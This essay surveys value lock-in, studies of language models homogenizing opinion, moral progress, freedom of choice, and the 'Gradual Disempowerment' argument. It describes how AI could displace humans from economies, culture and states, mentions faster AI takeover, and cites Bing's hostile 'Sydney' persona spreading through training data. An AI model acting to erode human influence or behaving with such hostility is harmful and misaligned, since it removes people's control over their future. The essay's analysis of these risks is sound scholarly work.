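In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that even a power that ruled the earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a reason to doubt that lock-in would last forever, but it would not help anyone who lived under such a power in the meantime. *Here Are The Pathways* uses a less demanding definition, under which any feature of the world that stays stable for centuries or more counts as lock-in. Centuries of stability would be enough to cause most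 of what people fear from lock-in.

### Whether language models narrow opinion

Present AI systems could make opinions more uniform and harder to change, even without enforcing a constitution. Companies train language models on what people write, people pick up ideas from the models, and companies train the next models on what those people write.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when such a loop would trap a population in a false belief. In their mathematical model, each user makes her own noisy measurements of some quantity and also consults a single AI, which knows only what the users tell it. She treats the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it partly repeats her own opinion. Everyone therefore counts the same evidence again and again. If there are *n* users, the AI gives each user's opinion a weight of *a*, and each user gives the AI's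 opinion a weight of *b*, the group becomes confident of a wrong answer whenever

*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

If this value is at or below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause the failure. But the model leaves out that real users check facts and talk to each other, and that AI systems have other sources.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority about four topics from a Reddit forum. The authority took its opinions from theirs. On every topic, the group's opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which also simulated people with language models, found that a neutral AI pulled groups toward the middle. The results of such simulations evidently depend heavily on their setup, and copies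 of one model may agree more readily than people do.

Qiu and colleagues analyzed a year of real ChatGPT conversations involving 167,062 people to measure how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three model updates, as the theory predicts. When the team followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures of variety declined after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant. The team does not know what caused the declines. What people write to a chatbot may also differ from what they believe.

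AI models produce a narrower range of arguments than people. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 New York Times debates with five models' answers to the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced essays in favor of basic hygiene but against overdoing it. One human writer discussed religious purification as a search for the sacred. Even when instructed to vary its answers, a typical model produced only about half of the human arguments. However, the newspaper presumably invited its contributors partly because they disagreed, so a random group of people would probably have shown less variety.

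Some of this sameness passes to people who let a model write for them. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a chatbot. Light users, who asked it for information or advice, wrote much like people without one. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write. The team avoided this problem in a second test by giving models essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. When asked to correct only the grammar, the models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion.

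Talking to AI models can change people's views without making them more alike. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, three quarters of them about policy proposals and the rest about travel. About 44% of the policy group said the conversation had changed their views, but the group's views did not converge. Their standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by about 0.1, although the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. In earlier experiments where citizens discussed the same proposals with each other, the standard deviation fell by 0.13.

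*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) examined values rather than opinions. It asked 200 adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to a chatbot for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed, AI-written text. The conversations moved people's priorities toward personal interests such as achievement and away from obligations to others. The shift had almost vanished by the next task, and participants' values had not become detectably more alike.

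*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies of creative work and also found a small but significant loss of variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found that contestants in programming competitions now write more similar code but solve the problems in ways as varied as before. There is therefore fairly good evidence that heavy use of language models makes people's writing more alike, but much weaker evidence that it does the same to their values. Experiments that last a few minutes also cannot show the effects of years of daily use.

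### Assistants that remember too well

A personal AI assistant might keep people's values from adapting by continuing to act on what they used to want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this possibility mathematically. In the model, each person's values move toward whatever suits current conditions, while her assistant pulls them back toward its estimate of her values, which it updates from her past values.

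In a simple model that leaves out the influence of friends and random changes of mind, conditions shift by 1 unit a year. A person who closes 10% of the gap between her values and those conditions each year eventually trails them by 10 units. If an assistant also pulls her 20% of the way back toward its picture of her each year, and corrects only 5% of the error in that picture, the picture eventually trails her by 20 units and she trails conditions by 50. If the assistant instead corrects half of the error each year, she trails conditions by only 14 units. Tomašev and colleagues likewise conclude that assistants tied to a fixed picture of their users risk locking in old values, and that more adaptive assistants would reduce the risk.

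Tomašev and colleagues' measure of success has the same limitation as Hanson's, because it rewards people for fitting their surroundings. In a society that was turning cruel, a person whose assistant kept her 50 units behind would score badly, even though she might be the only one still acting decently. They acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary.

### Too easy to change or too hard

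A society can slow the drift of its values by making its laws hard to repeal, but this raises the risk of lock-in, which it can avoid only if later generations are able to repeal those laws.

Suppose support for a cruel law comes and goes, so that the law is in force for 3 years out of every 10. If someone made all laws permanent at a random moment, there would be a 30% chance of always having this one and a 70% chance of never having it again. The expected amount of cruelty is the same whether or not the laws are made permanent. The choice between the two then depends partly on whether people learn from experience. If support for the law would have faded over the centuries, making the laws permanent early prevents that improvement, just as permanently fixing the values of 1700 would have preserved slavery. If support would have grown, making them permanent early probably avoids a great deal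 of harm.

A single world culture would be exposed to both dangers. Its mistakes would affect everyone, and there would be no other culture to learn from. A government that gained the power to fix values could also fix whichever values were popular at the time. By Hanson's account, MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Hanson objects because he relies on that competition to remove bad norms. But competition can also remove good norms, as happens in value erosion, so restoring it would replace one risk with another.

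Existing constitutions are meant to be stable but still allow change. Germany's allows most amendments if two thirds of both legislative chambers agree, but forbids any that would weaken its protection of human dignity. Even that rule lasts only as long as people uphold it. Germans could adopt a new constitution, and their judges and soldiers could refuse to enforce the old one, whereas machines that enforced it in the way MacAskill describes would not refuse.

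## When a change in values is a loss

People who want to stop values from drifting assume that the new values would be worse. Those who grow up with the new values will probably disagree, and may see today's morals the way people now see witch trials. If they approve of their own world, people today who disapprove of it may only be prejudiced.

That is a fair description of some cases. A change in values can be a correction, a loss or merely a difference:

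- **Correction of an error.** Judges in Europe stopped hanging witches after educated people stopped believing that witches could ruin a harvest.
- **Loss of something good.** Suppose people stop caring whether their friends are honest with them, because flattering software has made honesty feel rude. They may be perfectly cheerful, but nobody can trust a compliment.
- **Mere difference.** Mourners in China traditionally wore white, while mourners in Europe wore black. If the two had swapped colors, nobody would have been better or worse off.

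Many real changes are harder to classify as losses or corrections. When European gentlemen gave up dueling, fewer of them died over insults, but some may also have become less careful about keeping their word. Someone who thinks honor was always vanity will see the change only as a correction.

### What successors' approval can show

The simplest way to judge whether a change in values is a loss is to ask the people who live with the results. They know their society better than anyone else, but their approval is informative only if they would be less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose an outsider thinks a society is equally likely to be good or bad. If 90% of good societies and 30% of bad ones have their members' approval, learning that this society's members approve raises the chance that it is good to 75%. If 99% of both kinds have approval, the chance stays at 50%.

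In a hypothetical village with hereditary castes, one family must clean the latrines because its ancestors did. The priests teach that low birth is a punishment for misdeeds in an earlier life. The family believes them and says it is content.

*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the political theorist Jon Elster, is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People with adapted preferences have similarly stopped wanting what they cannot have. Elster asked why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies wants that it has shaped. One sign of an adapted preference is that the old wish returns when the obstacle goes away. A woman who was priced out of the city might say she prefers the country. If she would move back as soon as rents fell, her preference was adapted, but if she would stay, she may have learned to like the country.

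Elster applied this idea to the industrial revolution. Suppose a couple wants three rooms and has three, while their grandchildren want ten and have six. The grandchildren have twice as many rooms but are less satisfied. Anyone who judges only by how fully people's wants are satisfied must call this a decline, even if the couple wanted three rooms only because they had never imagined having more.

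In a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. The economist Amartya Sen doubted that the widows were so much healthier. He thought that people with little hope of a better life learn to expect little and stop complaining, so he preferred to ask what people are able to do, such as eat enough, read, or go out without shame.

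This argument is easy to abuse because all preferences are adapted to something, including rich suburbanites' love of cars, and a critic can dismiss any contented opponent as a victim of conditioning. The charge is more convincing when the critic can show that people choose differently once they have an alternative. There is some evidence of this for caste. B. R. Ambedkar, who came from a caste that others considered untouchable, studied in New York and London and became the caste system's best-known opponent. In 1956 he led several hundred thousand followers out of Hinduism and into Buddhism. Their decision suggests that many low-caste people had seemed content largely because they had no alternative.

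This test fails for minds engineered to enjoy servitude. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) raises the possibility that people will design digital minds that never complain and genuinely enjoy serving. Such a mind would not have given up any earlier wish. It would choose to keep serving even if its owner offered it freedom and fully explained how it had been engineered.

Rulers have tried to produce this kind of loyalty before. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours that masters often used slavery to acquire children whom they could raise as loyal servants. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families and trained them as soldiers and officials, some of whom became very powerful. But the sultans could not guarantee loyalty, and their soldiers sometimes overthrew them. If an engineer could guarantee approval, it would be worthless as evidence, because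 people would approve whether or not they had good reason to.

Few people pity a sheepdog because breeders made it love herding, and the servants' lives could still be good too. As with the happiness machines, that depends on whether pleasure is enough for a good life, which we can't determine from the servants' approval.

In other cases the successors are right to reject their ancestors' values. For much of the twentieth century, Irish families sent unmarried pregnant women to institutions, often to hide the shame. In 2021 an official inquiry found that about 9,000 children had died in the 18 institutions it examined, about 15% of those who had lived there. About two in five births in Ireland now take place outside marriage, and hardly anyone wants the old taboo back. A devout villager of 1930 would have called this change moral collapse, but if he also believed in mercy toward children,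 he already had a reason to condemn the institutions.

A change in values is therefore easier to defend if people approve of it without pressure, keep approving when they have other options, and can give reasons their ancestors could have understood. The end of the Irish taboo meets all three conditions, but engineered servitude fails the first because the designers left the servants no way to disapprove.

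### Whether present values deserve extra weight

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, quotes his remark that "valuable things command a certain loyalty." For example, someone who would trade a friend for a slightly wittier one does not love that friend. Cohen also thought that the wish to remake everything to suit ourselves is repugnant and, at its extreme, insane.

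Suppose a town can either add a building worth 5 units without losing anything, or demolish one worth 5 to make room for one worth 10. Both choices raise the total value by 5 units. Cohen would choose the first, while someone who cares only about the total would be indifferent.

Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, states the idea as a formula. One should replace *x* with *y* only if

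*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

where Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* has because it exists. Suppose that this extra weight is always 3, and that a society's custom of caring for the old at home is worth 10. A new arrangement worth 12 would not justify the change, but one worth 14 would.

Bader points out that if the society mistakenly adopts the arrangement worth 12, that arrangement gains the extra weight of 3 because it now exists. Under the same rule that should have prevented the mistake, people should then refuse to replace it, even with the arrangement worth 14. If existing values deserve extra weight, our successors will have the same reason to keep their values as we have to keep ours.

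Bader also suggests that if existence makes good things count for more, it might make bad things count for more too. A practice worth −10 would then count as −13, and replacing it with one worth −12 would look like an improvement. But once the new practice existed, it would count as −15, so people would have reason to replace it with one worth −14. A series of apparent improvements could make their society steadily worse. Bader thinks it would be better to say that valuable things have a status people should respect than to add units to their value.

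In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Samuel Scheffler (2018) makes a related case for bringing present attachments into decisions about the future. He argues that some of our strongest reasons for caring about humanity's future come from our attachments to things we already value and our disposition to preserve them. A person can believe chess is valuable without valuing it herself. If she does value it, she will be upset by its decline and see a reason to teach it to her children. She cannot be attached in the same way to a game nobody has invented yet. Scheffler sees no conflict between the disposition to preserve what we value and creativity, since keeping a tradition alive often takes imagination.

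In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, a review of Scheffler's book, Greaves objects that Scheffler's argument mostly describes what people care about and does less to show that they should care about it. The argument says we should worry about future people because we love humanity, but it leaves open why we should love humanity. The same problem arises for present values. A landlord in a caste society may be deeply attached to his tenants' deference. His attachment explains why he would grieve if they stopped bowing, but it gives them little reason to continue.

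How long such reasons last also matters. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the case for conserving things on the pain people feel when they lose something that has become part of their lives. On that account, giving up a custom can be a loss even if it was no better than its replacement. For example, a change in mourning colors can be a loss for an old widow who buried her husband in the old way. But the reason to keep the custom seems to disappear when the last person attached to it dies. A slow change would then do no harm of this kind, since each generation would grow up with the customs it had. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, instead favors a version of conservatism that depends on how the valuable things themselves fare. Such a reason could outlast everyone's attachments, though it applies more easily to a painting than to a moral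 belief.

An obvious objection to Cohen and Scheffler is that our ancestors could have used the same arguments against abolition. Slavery was an existing institution, and slaveholders were strongly attached to it. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called it "a positive good". Cohen anticipated this objection. He applied his conservatism only to matters outside justice and rejected political conservatism because he thought it preserved injustice. McPherson likewise holds that loving what is good in the world requires opposing what threatens it.

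This answers Calhoun only if one has already decided that slavery was unjust, and he denied that it was. To use Cohen's principle, people must first judge which of their practices are good, and their descendants may judge differently. The principle is still useful where nobody has a serious complaint. A town that enjoys its summer festival can keep it without proof that it is the best festival possible. But when keeping a practice deprives some people of their freedom, other people's fondness for the practice should count for very little.

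### Whether history shows moral progress

People judge past moral change by the values it produced. Most countries have abolished slavery, given women the vote and stopped torturing criminals in public, and many people trust the future because they see these changes as improvements. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it "trivial" that values have historically moved toward modern ones.

Even random changes in values would look like progress to the people who end up with them. Suppose a society answers yes or no to 100 moral questions, and each answer has a 10% chance of flipping at random every century.

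| Centuries before today | Answers that people today would share |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55 |
| 5 | 66 |
| 2 | 82 |
| 1 | 90 |
| 0 | 100 |

People today would see the past thousand years as an improvement from 55 acceptable answers to 100, while someone from the start of that period would see a decline from 100 to 55. After another thousand years, people would share only about 55 of today's answers and would see the change as progress.

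Historical changes in values do not look entirely random. Random changes would be as likely to take rights away from a group as to extend them, but in many countries over the past two centuries, slaves, the poor, women and religious minorities all gained rights. However, a steady trend can have causes unrelated to truth, and Forethought suggests several. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave, and different values could easily have spread instead if China had industrialized first or Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may also suit industrial economies, as Morris argues. Or people may have conformed so that they could trade and avoid conflict. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

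A better reply to the random-change objection is to look at the reasons for each change. The answers in the table flip for no reason, but people had reasons to turn against slavery. Defenders of American slavery had long argued that Africans were captives from just wars, whose enslavement was a merciful alternative to death. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown says that this argument came under fierce attack in the second half of the eighteenth century, when people came to see it as a convenient fiction. A slaveholder who sincerely believed that only a just war could make someone a slave had a reason, by his own standards, to reconsider. For many people, supporting abolition meant acting on something they already half believed, since, as Brown also notes, nearly every ethical tradition has called slavery "against nature" in one form or another.

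The views of the enslaved are further evidence that the rejection of slavery was a correction. They escaped and rebelled long before anyone organized a campaign on their behalf, so hatred of slavery is not just a modern value read into the past.

But there are not always reasons that both sides could accept. The farmer and the forager might agree about many facts and still disagree about rank. People also tend to notice good arguments for the views they already hold. If a future society had abandoned democracy, its historians could probably find earlier critics of voting and claim that everyone had always partly agreed with those critics.

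In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that humans can develop either an inclusive morality, which counts strangers, or an exclusive one, which mainly protects the group. Inclusive attitudes tend to flourish where people are safe and reasonably well off. When people face war, disease or scarcity, or when leaders persuade them that outsiders are a threat, exclusive attitudes tend to return. On their account, moral progress is real but depends on conditions that can disappear. Nazi Germany inherited much of Enlightenment thought and still forced about eleven million people to work during the Second World War.

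Brown is more skeptical that wealth improves morals. When 80,000 Hours asked him whether people come to value freedom and self-expression as countries grow richer and more educated, he called the idea wishful thinking, since the richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. This example counts less against Buchanan and Powell's theory than against the idea Brown rejected, because they claim only that safety and prosperity make inclusion easier.

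Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people may overrate progress even by their own standards. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible might regret that American women have averaged fewer than four children since the late nineteenth century, because otherwise more than a billion people might now live in the United States. Many past reforms happened because the victims could strike, protest and persuade, which farm animals cannot do.

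### Whether slavery could still be legal

A lost moral gain might never return if moral progress is not inevitable. MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that even the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. He drew heavily on Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006), which traces the origins of the British campaign against slavery.

Brown's explanation begins with the American Revolution. Many Britons already thought slavery was wrong but regarded it as part of how the world worked. During the conflict, American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American slaveholders. Slavery became a political issue, and opposing it became a way to show virtue. After the war, the cause also served other purposes for Quakers who wanted to strengthen their religious identity, evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable, and ambitious young men such as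 Thomas Clarkson. Brown thinks they were sincere, but he doesn't think sincerity alone would have produced a movement.

Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, points out that Brown stresses the unusual moment after Britain lost its American colonies, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. Wyman-McCarthy adds that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

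The economic evidence mostly supports them. Britain abolished slavery even though cotton mills made it more profitable. MacAskill reports that Britain paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, 40% of the Treasury's annual spending, and that enforcing abolition at sea and abroad cost almost 2% of national income a year from 1807 to 1867. Brown knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave up slavery because it no longer paid. He also doubts that machines would have ended it, since people have used slaves for more than field work, including as servants, soldiers and officials and for sexual exploitation.

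The historian David Eltis argues that abolition was likely anyway. Once people in northwestern Europe believed in equal rights and freedom from coercion, the contradiction with slavery put pressure on them to abolish it. French thinkers such as Montesquieu and Condorcet also condemned slavery. MacAskill replies that France's organized abolition movement took its inspiration from London, and that Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, eight years after the revolutionary government had abolished it. People can also live with such a contradiction for a long time, as Americans did when they held slaves for almost ninety years after declaring that all men are created equal.

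Brown's position varies. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", given how the world had looked in the eighteenth. In the Asterisk interview he said only that they were not inevitable, and that he was not calling them unlikely or highly contingent. He now gives more weight to new ideas about law and feeling than he did when he wrote his book, and he thinks Massachusetts might well have outlawed slavery even without the Revolution.

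There is good evidence that abolition could have come decades later. Saudi Arabia did not abolish slavery until 1962, and Mauritania did not until 1980. It is much harder to say whether slavery could have stayed legal and widespread for centuries more, because abolition spread around the world in a single wave, much of it under British pressure. Historians have no independent wave to compare it with.

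What happens after a moral gain is lost depends heavily on which side is right. Suppose a gain has a 5% chance of being lost in any century. If general conditions make the gain likely, so that it has a 50% chance of returning in each century after a loss, it will be in force about 91% of the time in the long run. If the gain depended on a rare combination of people and events, so that it has only a 1% chance of returning each century, it will be in force about 17% of the time.

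One loss could also lead to others. Brown thinks the campaign against slavery made the movement for women's rights more likely, and that disgust at whipping on plantations helped turn people against whipping in the navy. If he is right, a society that came to accept slavery again might lose part of the reasoning behind other rights. A future superpower could also spread its own, different values, just as British power spread abolition.

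Abolition can be a moral improvement even though it was contingent, just as a cure discovered by luck still cures people. But its contingency weakens the hope that a society that goes wrong will recover simply because its values are mistaken.

### With and without moral truths

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, there is a fact about whether a change in values is a correction or a loss, and either we or our successors could be mistaken. Successors who reason better than we do, perhaps with the help of very capable AI, would be more likely to know which it is. Their approval of the change would deserve considerable respect, unless competition or engineering had produced it.

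But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that knowing the moral truth would be enough. The correct morality might strike people as alien and demand things they do not want to do. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people might avoid learning the truth, as some avoid hearing about charities because they would feel obliged to give. Other philosophers deny that the belief necessarily motivates. If they are correct, a whole civilization could know what is right and ignore it.

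Even people who respect moral reflection may not want to act on its conclusions. Suppose you suspect that after thousands of years of thought you would see no good reason to favor your partner over a stranger. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this suspicion would stop many people from buying their partner a birthday present.

Moral anti-realists deny that there are such independent truths. On the simplest version of subjectivism, one anti-realist view, a future is better by your standards if you prefer it. A change that destroys what you care about is then a loss by your standards, whatever your successors think. It would be odd to call either your disapproval or their approval a mistake, because there is no neutral standard by which it could be one. Two people who know all the facts could disagree forever about whether the engineered servants have good lives, and neither would be wrong.

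A subjectivist can still give up values that rest on false beliefs, as the farmer might if he learned that the gods had not chosen his king. Forethought's essay argues that such corrections probably would not lead everyone to the same values. Current agreement is weak evidence that they would, because people have done very little moral reflection so far. People who start together and walk ten meters in different directions are still close, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Even two people who want only to maximize pleasure could disagree about which of the vast number of possible experiences is best.

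Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore put more hope in compromise than in agreement. Some people might want a familiar human society around the Milky Way's stars, while others want to fill distant galaxies with as much happiness as possible. If they divided the territory, each group could have nearly everything it wanted. The plan would fail if one group took all the power first, or if some groups tried to win concessions by threatening to create what others most hate.

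Compromise is also harder between generations. People today can set aside land, money or legal rights for a way of life they love, but they cannot negotiate with people who do not exist yet. Later generations will decide whether to honor the arrangement, unless people today take that decision away from them.

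## A worse outcome and a narrower range of options

Suppose people today did take that decision away from later generations, and decided well. Their descendants would be healthy and safe but unable to change anything important. That future could rate well in an outcome judgment, which is based on how good a future is. It could still rate poorly in an option judgment, which is based on how many worthwhile futures people's option set still lets them choose.

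| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide options** | A rich democracy whose people live well and can change their laws | A free country that keeps voting for ruinous policies |
| **Narrow options** | A kind guardian that gives people good lives and no say | A permanent dictatorship that starves its subjects |

The guardian might be a network of machines that runs a city. It cures the sick, settles quarrels fairly and gives all residents a pleasant home. They have friends, music and long lives, but they cannot vote the guardian out or leave. In the free country, voters cut spending on vaccines and flood defenses year after year. More children die and more houses wash away, although voters could restore the spending at the next election.

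Polling the guardian's city would not settle which place is better, because contented residents may have adapted their preferences to what they can have. Parents of sick children in the free country might happily move to the city, but many other people would refuse to raise a child somewhere she could never change the rules.

### Two meanings of "potential"

Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of humanity's "potential", which normally means what something could still become, so his definition is closer to an option judgment than to an outcome judgment. On the scale used earlier, having no future scores 0, today's world 5 and the best achievable future 100. If the guardian's city scores 20 and the free country 4, the guardian's people live far better. But if the guardian rules the whole world forever, humanity can never get beyond 20, which is a permanent and drastic loss of potential.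 The free country has lost nothing permanently as long as its voters can still change course.

One can also read "potential" as the value humanity could have achieved, which makes a catastrophe a large shortfall from that value. If a guardian reliably produced a future worth 95, there would be almost no shortfall, even though nobody would have any choice left. The definition is ambiguous between the two readings, but the difference matters only in cases like this one, where people get something very good without choosing it.

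An evolutionary future could be such a case, since Assadi's definition leaves open whether it is good or bad. He thinks it could be an existential catastrophe if it falls dramatically short of what was ideally possible. On this shortfall reading, an excellent future that competition happened to produce would not be a catastrophe. Assadi doubts that competition would produce one, because the best possible future may be many times better than a merely good one, and there is no reason to expect competition to lead to it.

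His definition of a chosen future is also broad. A compromise that satisfies nobody completely is a chosen future if the parties would have accepted it in bargaining. So is a future with fierce competition between firms, provided that someone set up the competition for a purpose. Only the dominant actors of the time need to have made the choice. If a small group told AGI systems what goals to pursue and the systems kept to them forever, Assadi would say that humanity had chosen its future, even though everyone born later would have no say. An unchosen future could leave people with more options than this one if the competition that produced it eventually died down.

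### Counting options and weighing them

In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu worked out what follows from three simple rules about how much freedom of choice a set of options gives:

1. All sets with a single option give the same freedom, because none of them allows a choice.
2. Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them gives more freedom.

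Together the rules imply that one must rank sets by how many options they contain. Suppose one café serves tea and coffee and another serves milk and juice. By the first rule, tea alone gives as much freedom as milk alone. Under the third rule, adding the same option to both sets keeps them equal, so tea and coffee give as much freedom as milk and coffee. Coffee alone also gives as much freedom as juice alone, so adding milk to both shows that milk and coffee give as much freedom as milk and juice. The two cafés therefore give the same freedom. Similar steps work for any two sets of equal size, and the second rule ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

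Pattanaik and Xu recognized the problem with this themselves. A red car adds very little to a traveler's freedom if she can already drive a blue one, but a lot if she could previously go only by train. The third rule ignores how similar the options are. Sen objected that counting also ignores what the options are worth. He thought that a choice among three terrible lives gives a person less freedom than a choice among three excellent ones, and that nobody could measure freedom without asking what people have reason to value.

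A girl leaving school in a fishing town can become a fisher, a boatbuilder, a teacher or a nurse. She would rate these lives 9, 8, 8 and 6 out of 10. Then machines take over all four jobs, and a company offers her 20 kinds of work scoring videos for advertisers. She would rate a life in any of them 2 out of 10.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 4 | 20 |
| Total worth of all options | 31 | 40 |
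| Worth of the best option | 9 | 2 |
| Options worth at least 5 | 4 | 0 |

She has more options than before, but she has lost every one she cared about. Counting her options misses this loss, and so does adding up their value, because many poor options add up to a large total. Looking only at her best option shows the loss. But by that measure, a guardian who assigned her to a fishing boat would have taken nothing from her, since fishing was her favorite anyway. Counting only the options above some threshold of value gives a more sensible result in both cases, though someone has to set the threshold and decide whose ratings to use.

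It also matters whether people can get a lost option back. If the town bans fishing for five years to let the fish recover, the girl can still become a fisher later. If the fish die out, neither she nor her grandchildren can fish there. The essay *human empowerment in an ai society* (2026) treats irreversibility as one of the main conditions under which ordinary processes leave people powerless. A standardized system is expensive to replace once everything depends on it, and a central authority has good reasons not to hand power back.

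These measures apply to one person at a time, but some options belong only to groups. Individuals can therefore gain choices while the group they belong to loses them. For example, each viewer in a country might have a million films to choose from, even though all the viewers acting together could not change the law on films.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could narrow humanity's options in this way without any machine rebelling. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states mostly give people something like what they want, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people to do the work, so they cannot neglect people too badly. If machines come to do the work better and more cheaply, the systems will no longer depend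 on people, and strikes and boycotts will lose much of their force.

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and about 60% of national output pays for labor. Firms grow coffee and build houses because people want them and have wages to spend. When AI takes over the work, people lose that income unless someone arranges another source. Firms can't easily hold back from using AI, because one that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes them easier to replace.

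Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means people control less and less of the economy, though they may grow richer from shares or government payments. Absolute disempowerment means they struggle to get necessities. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment. If people's total income doubles while the economy becomes 100 times as large, their share falls from 100% to 2%. They can afford twice as many telephones if the price stays the same, but only a fiftieth as much land if its price rises in step with the economy.

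Kulveit and colleagues would call relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's life became worse than it is today. Their judgment is about people's range of options, because people could no longer direct resources to the ends they choose.

**Culture.** Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and read, so an idea could soon spread among them even if it harms people. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting, though this has done little harm.

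A culture can also flourish and lose influence at the same time. Many Indigenous peoples in North America make more elaborate art than before and reach wider audiences, but they remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture as a whole might end up in a similar position.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines for its offices and police would need its citizens even less, and there would be no human officers to refuse an order to shoot. It might still look "highly efficient and even benevolent", with less crime and better services. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing laws meant. The result would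 be similar to the kind guardian, but it would come about without anyone deciding to install it.

Kulveit and colleagues do not expect the three systems to keep one another in check. For example, if a government replaced lost wages by paying everyone an income, it would solve the economic problem by making people dependent on the state. Citizens used to fund the state and could no longer threaten to stop. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence, which they consider an existential catastrophe, and might even die out.

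### Whether owners would keep control

Owning the machines and collecting the profits might not protect people, according to David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he pointed out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the industrial revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth, and that kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. He expects a small group who nominally own a vast machine economy, but neither run nor understand it, to be just as vulnerable.

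Duvenaud thinks the early stages could be very pleasant, with cheap goods and luxurious apartments. The danger comes once the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. A few dozen people living on an acre might then look decadent to a government that could use the same acre and sunlight to run millions of digital minds. He admits that this is one of the "fuzzier parts" of the argument and that people might go on collecting a small rent forever. He still puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%. That figure includes faster kinds of AI takeover, but it is hard to reconcile with so many admitted gaps.

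The royal example also fits the theory less well than it seems to. English kings lost their power through open conflict, not through a series of sensible delegations that nobody noticed. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688 when an army landed to remove him. The example shows that legal ownership cannot protect a ruler whom others no longer need, but it suggests that a ruler who is losing power will probably notice and fight.

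Even if owners kept control of their machines, most people could lose out because they own very little. A few thousand shareholders might control the economy and, through it, the state. Humanity would still have options for its future, but nearly everyone alive would have lost the power to choose among them.

### Resistance and a bad starting point

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats people as onlookers. Every feedback loop it describes makes matters worse. He calls this technological determinism and argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. Displaced professionals may organize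 better than the textile workers did, but they may also face an opposing bloc of workers whose jobs depend on AI companies.

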